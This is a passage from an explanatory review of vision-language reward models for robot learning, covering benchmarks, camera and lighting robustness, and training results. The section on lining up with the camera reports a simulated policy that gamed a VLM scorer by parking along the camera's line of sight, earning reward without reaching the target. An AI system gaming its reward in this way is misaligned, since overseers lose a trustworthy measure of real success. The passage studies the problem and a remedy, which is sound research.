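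Shuffling is also a harsh test for a model that estimates progress, because if every frame gets its correct progress value, the average over the video is the same in any order. ReWiND's near-zero changes under mild shuffling therefore don't prove that it ignores the task. Its 19 per cent rise on real videos with shuffled chunks is harder to explain this way.

The appendix follows the camera angle further on videos from ManiSkill, another simulator. It reports how many times larger ReWiND's change was than DiTaR's.

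| Camera turn | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

A user can't judge from a ratio whether either reward is stable enough, because a ratio of 5 could mean 1 per cent against 5, or 15 per cent against 75.

DiTaR also had an advantage in its training data. About 95 per cent of it came from three large collections of real robot videos with different robots and viewpoints, while the rival models learned from expert videos of the simulated tasks. DiTaR's rewards changed much less on real videos than on simulated ones, which is consistent with varied real data making it more robust, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the two-stage training. The developers also chose the edits and ran the rival methods themselves.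 The results are decent evidence that heavy lighting changes can shift a reward by tens of per cent, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from DiTaR's design.

### A general-purpose VLM under real lamps

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) used the other design, physically changing real scenes. Its system helps a robot plan by having GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, judge from an image whether certain statements are true, such as whether an object is resting on a plate. A success detector would answer almost the same question for the cup. GPT-5 was not trained on the robots' images.

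The researchers photographed a tabletop setup with a single Franka arm from two viewpoints and under two lighting conditions. They also replaced the objects with others of the same kind. They used about five object arrangements per condition and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Fact | Near view | Far view | First lighting | Second lighting | Other objects |
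|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The gripper holds the object | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The mug is full | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing is on the plate | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 100 |
| The object rests on the plate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
| The plate is dirty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changing the lighting made almost no difference. In a test with a second, two-armed robot and a jar, a knife and a slice of bread, GPT-5 judged all twelve facts correctly under the first lighting condition. The second condition cast heavy shadows over the objects, and accuracy fell to 80 per cent for two facts about the right gripper, 73 per cent for whether the knife was in a container and 87 per cent for whether the bread had a layer of spread. Accuracy on the other eight facts stayed at 100 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude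 that the VLM is generally robust to lighting except in extremely difficult conditions.

That conclusion rests on few images, so a couple of misread ones can move a figure by 10 or 20 points. The test also measured whether answers were right, so it doesn't show how often the answer changes when the same arrangement is lit by a different lamp. Heavy shadow may also hide the details needed to answer.

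Errors of this size matter because a robot often relies on several judgments at once. If a plan depends on six facts and the VLM independently gets each right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all six right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). In the main experiment with the single arm, overall accuracy was 86.7 per cent, and errors about whether the gripper was empty and what it held caused all the planning failures.

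### Clutter, colour and unfamiliar objects

Those two errors both involved a sponge. Yang and colleagues suspect that its colour was too close to the background's. If so, a different tablecloth could have prevented the errors, and a kitchen worktop that matched the sponge could cause them again. They also suggest that GPT-5 did better with the two-armed robot partly because its background had fewer distractions. No controlled test supports either explanation, since the two robots also had different cameras, objects and tasks.

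Swapping objects caused another kind of error. When the plate was smaller, GPT-5 sometimes took it for a saucer and denied that the teapot stood on a plate, which is why accuracy for that fact fell to 73 per cent. The model may have perceived the scene correctly but used a different word for the plate. A clearer instruction, such as "the small white plate", might help more than better lighting or another camera.

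Whether replacing an object is an irrelevant change depends on the instruction. Replacing a red cup with a blue one doesn't matter for "put the cup on the plate", but it does for "put the red cup on the plate". An extra object can also affect the task. A fork beside the plate is just clutter, but a second plate makes either instruction ambiguous, and a tall jug in front of the cup hides the evidence needed to score the task.

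The tests above give little guidance on how large each of these effects is. Luo's average combines added shapes with nine other edits, and DiTaR's table has no row for clutter or for object colour and texture. Someone with a scorer that needs only the final image could measure the effect of clutter in a few minutes. They would leave the cup on the plate, add one harmless object at a time, and photograph the scene after each addition. They would repeat the series with the cup beside the plate, to catch a scorer that scores every image as a success. Changing the cup's colour between series would test the effect of colour separately.

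Such a test has to use the scorer the robot will use, because models differ in what they get wrong. On five images of the single-arm scene, GPT-5 was right about the empty gripper 60 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, was always right. For the dirty plate, GPT-5 was always right and Qwen3-VL-235B was right 80 per cent of the time.

### Reference frames from a demonstration

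An instruction leaves open what the cup, the plate and the finished job look like. *Yuheng* supplies pictures of them. A user picks a few key frames from one successful demonstration and gives each a progress value. For the cup, these could be 0 for the untouched table, 0.3 for the grasp, 0.7 for the cup above the plate and 1 for the cup at rest on it. The model receives the instruction, the labelled frames and one current image, and outputs a probability π for each reference frame. The progress score is the weighted average

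$$\hat p = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the value of frame *i* and *K* is the number of frames. If the model gives 25 per cent to the grasp and 75 per cent to the cup above the plate, the score is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.60.

The model uses the values it receives. Changing the label of the middle frame of a drawer-closing task from 20 to 60 per cent, while keeping all the images the same, raised the score at that moment from 20.3 to 59.9 per cent.

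Reference frames could help the model handle appearance. If the demonstration comes from the same kitchen, its frames share the tablecloth, lamp and camera angle with the current image, so the main differences are the positions of the arm and the cup. Frames from another kitchen lack this advantage, and the model has to identify which differences matter.

The training encourages the model to do that. The current image and the reference frames usually come from different attempts at the same task, and the attempt in the current image may have failed. The labels follow a written description of the task's stages rather than elapsed time, so a robot that drops the cup loses progress.

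The most striking evidence of transfer comes from a single task, putting a cucumber in a blue crate. Given four reference frames showing a human hand, the model scored a successful attempt by a two-fingered gripper at 97.6 per cent and one by a five-fingered robot hand at 90.1 per cent. In a third attempt, the robot hand grasped the cucumber but dropped it outside the crate, and the score rose to 42.3 per cent before falling to 1.1 per cent. The hand, arm and viewpoint all differed greatly from the reference, so the model can match stages of a task across large changes in appearance, though three attempts are too few to show how often it does.

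On a benchmark of 90 unfamiliar tasks, the larger of the two Yuheng models had a mean absolute error of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the same reference frames. The smaller Yuheng model had an error of 11.3 points, compared with 22.9 for Robometer, which is built on the same VLM but had no reference frames. The benchmark probably favours Yuheng somewhat, because its labels came from the same annotation method as Yuheng's training labels, followed by human checks.

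Most of this gain depended on the better labels and the more varied attempts that they made usable. *Yuheng* also tests a version that still received the reference frames but learned from labels based on elapsed time. Its error was 21.9 points for the smaller model, about the same as Robometer's, and 24.6 for the larger one. None of the paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, removes the reference frames and keeps the better labels. The benchmark also doesn't vary lighting, clutter or object colour separately, so the frames plausibly help when appearance changes, but this hasn't been measured.

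A change of lighting could shift the weighted average even when the most likely reference frame stays the same. Suppose the cup is on the plate and the model gives 98 per cent to the last reference frame and 2 per cent to the one before. The score is 0.99. In dim light the model might spread its probabilities over the four frames as 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent. The finished state is still by far the most likely, but the score falls to 0.77, and a robot set to stop at 0.9 would keep going. Because the frame values run from 0 to 1, uncertainty can only lower the score of a finished job and can only raise the score of an untouched table. A user could catch some of these cases by checking the probabilities as well as the average, and could record a second demonstration in the evening if the robot also works after dark.

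## Benchmarks across many robots and rooms

The tests of wording, camera and appearance mostly change one thing at a time. In benchmarks built from large collections of robot recordings, the robots, tables, cameras and phrasing of instructions all vary together, because the recordings come from many laboratories. The scorer gives each episode a score, which the tester compares with one that a person has assigned or checked.

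Benchmarks that span many robots and rooms measure accuracy across a variety of real settings, which simulators and edited images only approximate, but they can't isolate the cause of an error. Suppose a scorer does well on recordings from laboratory A, where one arm moves blocks in front of a tripod, and badly on those from laboratory B, where two arms fold towels under a head-mounted camera. The camera, the towels, the second arm or the phrasing could be the cause, and more recordings from A and B wouldn't show which. These benchmarks also don't measure invariance, because they don't pair attempts that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

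### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues published RoboRewardBench in January 2026. It has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, each with a score from 1 to 5 that one person checked. A thousand episodes come from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and grade the results. The rest come from 22 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many research groups.

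Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two of their own, RoboReward 4B and 8B. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of six of these models, averaged over the 23 sources, and each model's error on its best and worst sources. The general-purpose models date from 2025.

| Model | Average | Best source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
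| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 0.300 | 2.070 |

The gap between a model's best and worst source is far larger than the gap between the models' averages. RoboReward 8B ranks first and GPT-5 mini second, but GPT-5 mini was more accurate on 12 of the 23 sources. On one set of household tasks with a Franka arm, RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.200 and GPT-5 mini 0.317, so GPT-5 mini is probably the better choice for a similar set-up.

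Some of the spread is noise. GPT-5 mini's best figure comes from only 19 episodes, on which its errors total three levels, so one more error of a single level would have raised the figure from 0.158 to 0.211. The average gives those 19 episodes the same weight as the 1,000 from RoboArena.

The hardest source shows two xArm robots handling a towel, filmed from the robots' side. All 22 models had errors of at least 1.0 on it. Viewpoint alone probably doesn't explain this, since RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.340 on another set filmed from the robot's side. But the benchmark can't separate the effects of the second arm, the crumpled cloth and the instructions.

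The benchmark is easier than a real room in one respect, because GPT-5 mini screened the examples before the human check and was instructed to reject any video too unclear to judge. This screening may also have raised GPT-5 mini's own score, since it tended to remove examples whose labels differed from GPT-5 mini's judgments.

Lee and colleagues also show individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to the attempt that left a drawer shut, but 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey hanging above the towel it should have been lying on. When the researchers asked it to describe the shut-drawer video, the model correctly named the objects, including a can of green beans in the background, but then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which didn't happen. The model could make this kind of mistake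 in a familiar room too.

### Keeping the video and swapping the instruction

The Open X-Embodiment recordings in the dataset are all successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them alone could learn to always output 5. Lee and colleagues made failure examples from the existing videos. GPT-5 mini describes a video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A text model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, "clean the pot on the stove" gets the lowest score, while an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. The researchers also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction.

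A model can't fit these examples if it ignores the instruction. When the same video has a score of 5 under one instruction and 1 under another, a model that looks only at the video gives both the same score *c*. Its average error is then

$$\frac{|5-c|+|1-c|}{2}\ \ge\ 2$$

The method has no similar penalty for giving paraphrases unequal scores. The planning prompt forbids instructions that paraphrase each other, and the screening prompt rejects an example if its name for the main object is only a related term. The training data therefore contain many cases where a small change in wording lowers the score, and probably few where it leaves the score unchanged. A model could learn from this to score unfamiliar phrasing lower, although RoboRMBench found specialised reward models more stable under paraphrase than general ones.

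Without the swapped instructions and shortened videos, the 4B model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797, so someone testing only on RoboArena would have concluded that these extra examples didn't help.

Even so, the trained models can miss an obvious mismatch between the instruction and what the robot does. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction is to put an onion in a pot, but the robot puts an egg on the pot and leaves the onion on the table. The correct score is 1, but RoboReward 4B gave 4 and RoboReward 8B gave 5.

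### From benchmark error to a trained robot

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a more accurate reward model trains a better robot policy. They took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, along with the untrained original, and measured each version's error on recordings it hadn't seen. They then used each version to train policies on three manipulation tasks. The reward models' accuracy and the policies' success had a correlation of 0.83.

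That is strong evidence that large differences in error matter, but the versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, so it provides little evidence about small differences, such as the 0.026 between the top two models on RoboRewardBench. The recordings and the robot training also used the same simulated tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy in one room predicts results in another.

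A trial on a real WidowX arm compared two VLM scorers with a person who rewarded each success. On a task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the robot's success rate started at 5 per cent. Training raised it to 75 per cent with human rewards, 50 per cent with RoboReward 8B and 10 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On a drawer task, it started at 10 per cent and reached 90, 80 and 45 per cent, in the same order. Neither setting was in RoboReward's training data, though the data included thousands of recordings of the same type of arm.

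The two VLMs rank in the same order here as on the benchmark. But each figure is based on 20 attempts, so the gap between RoboReward and the human on the drawer task is two attempts.

### Robometer in six new scenes

Robometer, the reward model that Tu and colleagues tested from 17 cameras, learned from about a million trajectories of 21 types of robot, plus some videos of people. Many of the trajectories are failures with no progress labels. To use them, Liang and colleagues trained the model to compare two videos under one instruction, as well as to estimate progress. If *p* is the probability it gives to the better video, the loss for the comparison is

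$$L = -\log p$$

The loss is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. Labeling only requires deciding which of the two attempts was better, not how much progress a failed attempt made.

Some pairs contrast a good and a bad attempt at the same task. Others contrast a normal video with one that software has partly rewound, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The rest pair videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. If those two videos always came from different laboratories, the model might learn to recognise the right one by its surroundings, such as the tablecloth. Liang and colleagues therefore take both videos from the same dataset in half of these pairs, so that the surroundings are more alike.

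Robometer was tested on new recordings from six scenes at three universities. On successful attempts, the correlation between predicted progress and time was no lower in the new scenes (0.94) than on familiar datasets (0.92). But this correlation doesn't measure how well the model scores failures. A version trained without the comparisons reached 0.91 in one new scene, yet its ranking of good and bad attempts there was barely better than chance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.08.

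Nobody knows whether the full model's ranking gets worse in new scenes. The failures in the familiar test set all come from simulators, so Liang and colleagues didn't compute a ranking score for it. Liang and colleagues do give one for each new scene, and compare the full model with a version trained only on RoboReward's 45,000 examples:

| New scene | 45,000 examples | A million trajectories |
|---|---|---|
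| Southern California, Franka arm | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Southern California, two Koch arms | 0.533 | 0.477 |
| Southern California, Trossen arms | 0.646 | 0.569 |
| Southern California, xArm | 0.403 | 0.750 |
| MIT, Franka arm | 0.479 | 0.572 |
| UT Dallas, SO-101 arm | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| Average | 0.552 | 0.643 |

These scores mean that the full model puts roughly 74 to 93 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the scene. The larger collection raised the average but lowered the score in two of the six scenes. The Koch arms performed 20 tasks and the SO-101 arm only a few pick-and-place ones, so the low score for the Koch arms may be due to the tasks rather than the room or the camera.

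### RoboJev on a familiar robot and on others

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a VLM on 52,598 episodes to detect task success. The model takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from each other camera where available, and outputs the probability that the robot did the task. It had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on 268 held-out episodes of the SO-101, a type of arm in its training data. These episodes share a physical environment with some of the training recordings.

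Chen also tested it on 459 episodes from Robometer's collection of new scenes. These episodes come from laboratories and robot set-ups that were absent from this fine-tuning. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all from the second half of 2026, received only four frames.

| Model | SO-101 episodes | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2 | 78.2 |
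| The VLM it started from | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| Robometer | 67.7 | 59.8 |

The second set is evidently harder for all three models. Accuracy falls by 17 points for RoboJev, 15.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 for Claude Opus 5.5. Chen didn't fine-tune the last two on the SO-101, so RoboJev's drop may not be due to the unfamiliar room. Comparing RoboJev with the VLM it started from is more informative, because both models received the same images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 7 points on the familiar robot and lowered it by 1 point on the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

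Many of the errors in the unfamiliar laboratories come from the threshold. RoboJev gives a randomly chosen success from that set a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 89 per cent of the time, but its probabilities are often too low. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate is 14.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 on the SO-101 episodes. A lower threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, and Chen suggests using labelled local recordings to choose it.

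Robometer shows the same pattern more strongly. On recordings from the same collection, its progress estimates follow time almost perfectly in successful attempts, but it distinguishes success from failure only 60 per cent of the time with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

A third test used one clip from each of 200 public datasets. RoboJev was right on 126 of the 135 clips with a clear outcome, or 93.3 per cent. For the other 65, the person who labelled them couldn't tell from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The accuracy figure excludes these 65, though a detector in use would have to handle such clips. Chen did not test how RoboJev responds to paraphrases.

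### Newer models and different set-ups

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on both RoboRewardBench and Robometer's new scenes. Its own reward model, Flora-Rewarder, is part of NVIDIA's system for labelling robot data.

| Model | Date | RoboRewardBench, MAE | New scenes, Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | October 2026 | 0.400 | 0.720 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.554 | 0.823 |
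| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.882 | 0.631 |
| Robometer | March 2026 | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| RoboReward 8B | January 2026 | 0.665 | 0.470 |

The lowest error on RoboRewardBench has fallen by 40 per cent since January, but three of the general-purpose models from 2026 have larger errors than GPT-5 mini had in the original test. A different model ranks first on each of the two benchmarks.

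Such comparisons across papers are rough, because the way a tester queries a model can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *D&A* (2026) tests a method that separates describing the video from judging it, and reports an MAE of 0.63 and a tau of 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, both worse than Leng and colleagues' figures for the same model. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a different scoring method with eight repeated evaluations cut the error from 1.11 to 0.72. Results vary even for a fixed reward model. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on the RoboArena episodes, where Lee and colleagues measured 0.768. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two papers may therefore reflect only the set-up.

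New scenes may also stop being new to models once their recordings are public, because developers can train on them. The method improved Gemini 4 Argon on another benchmark but not on Robometer's new-scene recordings, so *D&A* suggests that Google may have trained the model on those recordings.

A model can judge final outcomes well and still miss the moment when a robot fails. Leng and colleagues had people label the quality of a two-armed robot's actions every half-second in 40 episodes. GPT-6 Astra detected none of the steps labelled as failures. Flora-Rewarder detected 53 per cent, but also marked about 11 per cent of normal steps as failures.

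### A good average with one bad room

A model with a low average error can still judge some kinds of clips poorly. *RoboGrade* (2026) tests how well VLMs judge the quality of a robot's work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall error and was the most accurate model on 17 of the 23 source datasets. It correctly classified over 93 per cent of the clips without harm, but only 34 per cent of those with severe harm.

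The same can happen with a room. Suppose a tester records 100 attempts to put a cup on a plate in each of ten kitchens, half of them successful, and compares two success detectors.

| | Kitchens 1 to 9 | Kitchen 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 97% correct | 52% correct | 92.5% |
| Detector B | 90% correct | 90% correct | 90% |

Detector A performs best on average. But in kitchen 10, where a white plate stands on a white worktop, it accepts all 50 successes and 48 of the 50 failures. A robot that used A there to decide when to move on would do so after nearly every failed attempt. If the tester had recorded only 20 attempts in that kitchen, with the same error rates, A would have judged 96 per cent of all the recordings correctly, and the problem would have been even harder to notice.

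Publishing the ten figures separately would warn the owner of kitchen 10. The owner of an eleventh kitchen wouldn't know from the figures which of the ten it resembles, but could find out with little work by filming ten failed attempts and running detector A on them. If the kitchen is like kitchen 10, the detector will probably accept nine or ten of the attempts.

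## What robots learn from rewards that shift

A shifted score does no harm if the robot still learns the task, but researchers can't tell whether it does by scoring recordings. They have to change the camera or the objects, train a policy on the resulting rewards and measure its success with something other than those rewards, such as the simulator's records or a person's judgment.

In these experiments, if the policy also uses the camera images, moving the camera can make the task harder to learn even when the rewards are perfect. Tests on recordings don't have this confound. The cleanest design gives the policy joint angles and object positions, and uses the images only to compute the reward.

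### A humanoid learning to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues used this design in an early experiment, first released in 2023. CLIP compared each image of a simulated humanoid with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", and training used the images only for this comparison. The simulator's standard graphics looked artificial, so the researchers gave the humanoid and the background more realistic colours and textures. They also replaced the standard camera, which followed the humanoid, with a fixed one angled slightly downwards.

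| Camera | Textures | Attempts in which the humanoid knelt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | Realistic | 91% |
| Fixed | Realistic | 100% |

Each attempt lasted 100 steps, and one of the authors counted it as a success if the humanoid knelt for at least half of them. The textures made most of the difference. The researchers didn't train a policy with the new camera and the old textures, so the effect of the camera alone is unknown. With the new textures, the camera could raise the success rate by at most nine percentage points.

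In a simpler task, a car has to reach the top of a mountain. With the standard graphics, CLIP's reward peaked roughly at the goal but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and the researchers couldn't train a successful policy. With realistic textures, the car succeeded every time under most reward settings. Comparing only images of the car at the top and bottom of the mountain could have failed to reveal the problem.

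The settings varied a correction for irrelevant image content. Besides the goal sentence, the researchers wrote a neutral one, such as "a humanoid robot", and drew a line *L* between the embeddings of the two sentences. If *s* is the image embedding and *g* the goal embedding, both of length 1, the reward is

$$R = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\rVert^2$$

With α = 0, the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, the projection removes everything at right angles to the line, which should include much of the background. For kneeling, intermediate values of α brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with small CLIP models. The humanoid had failed to learn three poses, such as standing with crossed arms, and it still failed with the correction.

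Rocamonde and colleagues also trained the kneeling policy using rewards from CLIP models of four sizes. The rewards matched human labels smoothly better as model size increased, but the policy's success rate was 0 per cent with the three smaller models and 100 per cent with the largest. If a change in lighting degrades a reward in a similar way, the robot might learn as well as before or not at all, and we couldn't tell which from the size of the change in the score.

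### Choosing among four cameras

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of camera affects learning. Its simulated humanoids learned from a benchmark's task reward plus a term based on a video version of CLIP. The policies again used the simulator's state, so the camera affected only the reward. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, for training with each camera alone and with all four.

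| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a chair (hard version) | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Any camera works for standing. For sitting, the side cameras at 90° and 270° work best, probably because they show the distance between the humanoid and the chair. Each result is an average over three training runs, and many have a standard deviation above 100, so only the largest differences are informative.

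Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised the return by 96 to 98 points on running, sliding and sitting. Those gains match the differences between four views and the 90° camera alone. Four views scored 305 points higher than the 180° camera on sitting but 126 points lower on running. Using several cameras therefore protects against a bad choice of camera, but someone who knows the best camera for a task may do better with that one alone.

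The method doesn't average the cameras' scores. It films one in nine attempts from a randomly chosen camera and uses the scores to train a function *f*, which gives each body position a number for its relevance to the task. For two videos with scores ψ₁ and ψ₂, the function learns to satisfy

$$\sigma\big(\bar f_1-\bar f_2\big)\approx\sigma\big(\psi_1-\psi_2\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

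where the bars denote averages over each video's body positions. Suppose the front camera adds 0.1 to every score. The function receives joint angles and no images, so it can't tell which camera filmed an attempt. The extra 0.1 favours the first video in some pairs and the second in others, and largely cancels out. A second loss term gives similar representations to body positions whose videos look similar, and results were unstable without it.

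The VLM's part of the reward then compares the current body position with those in the ten best-scoring sequences so far:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\big]$$

A camera that inflates scores can still influence which ten sequences enter this comparison. Luo and colleagues say the added term vanishes once the robot matches the best sequences, but under the formula it levels off at *w* log ½, or about −0.69 times the weight *w*. That constant is harmless in episodes of fixed length, but it gives the robot a slight incentive to finish early when episode length varies.

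Adding a VLM's score carelessly can be worse than leaving it out. When Luo and colleagues added single-image similarity to the task reward for running, the return fell from 648 to 15. The image score is highest for the pose that looks most like running, so it rewards the humanoid for holding that pose instead of alternating its legs.

### Opening a box after the camera has moved

Xu and colleagues tested reused rewards on a real robot arm. Their method, FLORA, is unrelated to the NVIDIA system of the same name described earlier. It learns a reward from five demonstrations of a task and bases it on how objects move instead of how the image looks.

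A user first marks the relevant parts, such as the gripper and the box lid, in one reference image, which takes about a minute. At the start of each episode, a vision model finds the same parts in the first frame. A tracker then estimates the three-dimensional paths of points on them, and the software expresses those paths relative to an object in the scene. A gripper three centimetres above the lid's edge is therefore measured at that height from every camera, provided the tracker estimates depth correctly. The lid's colour doesn't matter either, as long as the vision model finds the lid.

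A short program turns these positions into a progress estimate. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, writes candidate programs, and an optimiser sets their numbers, such as the distance that counts as a grasp. Programs do well in this search if they identify the stage of the task, give estimates that rise over time in the demonstrations, and rarely produce a negative shaping reward. The chosen program's estimate is used as the potential in potential-based shaping, with added bonuses for new levels of progress. The program receives no instruction while it scores, so paraphrasing the instruction can't change its output.

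In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared FLORA with three learned reward models on eight tasks. They rotated the camera by 30 degrees or changed the colour and size of the objects, keeping the gripper and the objects in view. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation between the model's ranking of attempts and the simulator's, followed by the margin, which is the average reward for successful attempts minus the average for failed ones.

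| Condition | LIV, fine-tuned | VLC | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Camera rotated | 0.38 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.46 |
| Objects changed | 0.39 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.32 |

ReWiND still ranked attempts moderately well after the camera moved, but its margin between success and failure almost disappeared, so a robot learning from it would have received nearly the same reward for both. VLC's margin rose slightly, but it had been so small that the model hardly distinguished success from failure even before the camera moved.

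FLORA stayed ahead, but its margin fell by more than two-fifths when the camera rotated and by three-fifths when the objects changed. The second drop was proportionally larger than LIV's on the same objects. Object size may be part of the reason, since a distance threshold that suits one box can be wrong for a bigger one.

Xu and colleagues then trained a real Franka arm to open a box. They reused each reward model without retraining it and gave the robot 30 minutes to learn in each changed condition. The ReWiND model used here had been trained on both a large collection of robot recordings and demonstrations of the task. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts.

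| Condition | Training time | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 minutes | 8 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 40 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Camera moved by nearly 45° | 30 minutes | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 30 minutes | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 30 minutes | 0 | 17 |
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 30 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 30 minutes | 0 | 19 |

ReWiND produced fewer successes after 30 minutes with the camera moved than after 20 minutes in the original set-up. It produced none with either new box. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge.

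The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the policy used the same camera as the reward model. If it did, moving that camera could have slowed learning by itself, so the drop from 20 successes to 15 under FLORA may not be due to the reward. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because any difficulty with the policy's view should have affected both. A third policy, rewarded only for success, doesn't help separate the effect of the policy's view from that of the reward, because it never opened the box within an hour even in the original set-up.

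The new boxes raise a similar problem, since a different size can make the physical task harder. Xu and colleagues also report no repeated training runs on the real arm, so the 20 attempts measure how reliable a trained policy is, but not how much the result would vary with retraining. Still, the differences, 15 successes against 2, and 35 against 0 over the two new boxes, are too large to be explained by chance in the attempts.

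It's less clear which part of FLORA is responsible. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, but tested each version only in the original set-up and with objects in new positions. When they replaced the written program with a neural network, the estimates followed time more closely in successful attempts, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97, but the correlation for ranking good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

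FLORA can fail when something hides the objects, and preparing its reward takes one to eight hours per task. It also assumes that progress never has to reverse. If a peg jams and the robot has to pull it partway out, the shaping reward penalises that step.

### Lining up with the camera

In the experiments so far, someone other than the robot changed the view, but a robot can also learn to exploit a view that never changes. Students at Stanford saw this in a 2025 course project that has not been peer-reviewed. A simulated arm had to bring its gripper to a red target, and a general-purpose VLM scored images from one camera.

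Before training, the students checked how well the reward tracked the true distance between the gripper and the target. The correlation between reward and closeness was about 0.6 when the two were side by side in the image, but about −0.2 when one was in front of the other. The trained policy exploited this weakness. Over 80 per cent of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, where the gripper appeared to touch the target, but it reached the target in only 7 per cent of attempts.

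The students then scored half of the simulated robots from the front and half from the side. The success rate rose to 41 per cent, and the clustering along the line of sight disappeared. To see why, suppose a gripper stops 10 centimetres in front of the target. Its score might be 1.0 from the front and 0.4 from the side, for an average of 0.7. If the policy's input doesn't include which camera is used for scoring, the policy can average 1.0 only by reaching the target.

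This remedy works when the second camera shows the direction that the first one can't. It wouldn't help if the arm hid the target from both. The students doubted that it would work in many other settings. They tested the exploit on one task, with few training runs because each took more than 30 hours.

### False positives and false negatives

The exploit depends on false positives, where the scorer rewards a failed attempt. A changed view can also cause false negatives, where the scorer rejects a success. Lee and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarding successes weakens the signal.

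*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two errors at equal rates. The system divides a task into steps, such as grasping a cup and then carrying it, and gives each step its own reward. When a verifier judges a step complete, the next reward takes over. For this comparison, the researchers replaced the VLM's natural errors with artificial ones and trained policies on simulated tasks with three random seeds.

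| Error rate of the verifier | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| No errors | 94.0% |
| Rejects 30% of completed steps | 66.0% |
| Accepts 30% of incomplete steps | 21.8% |

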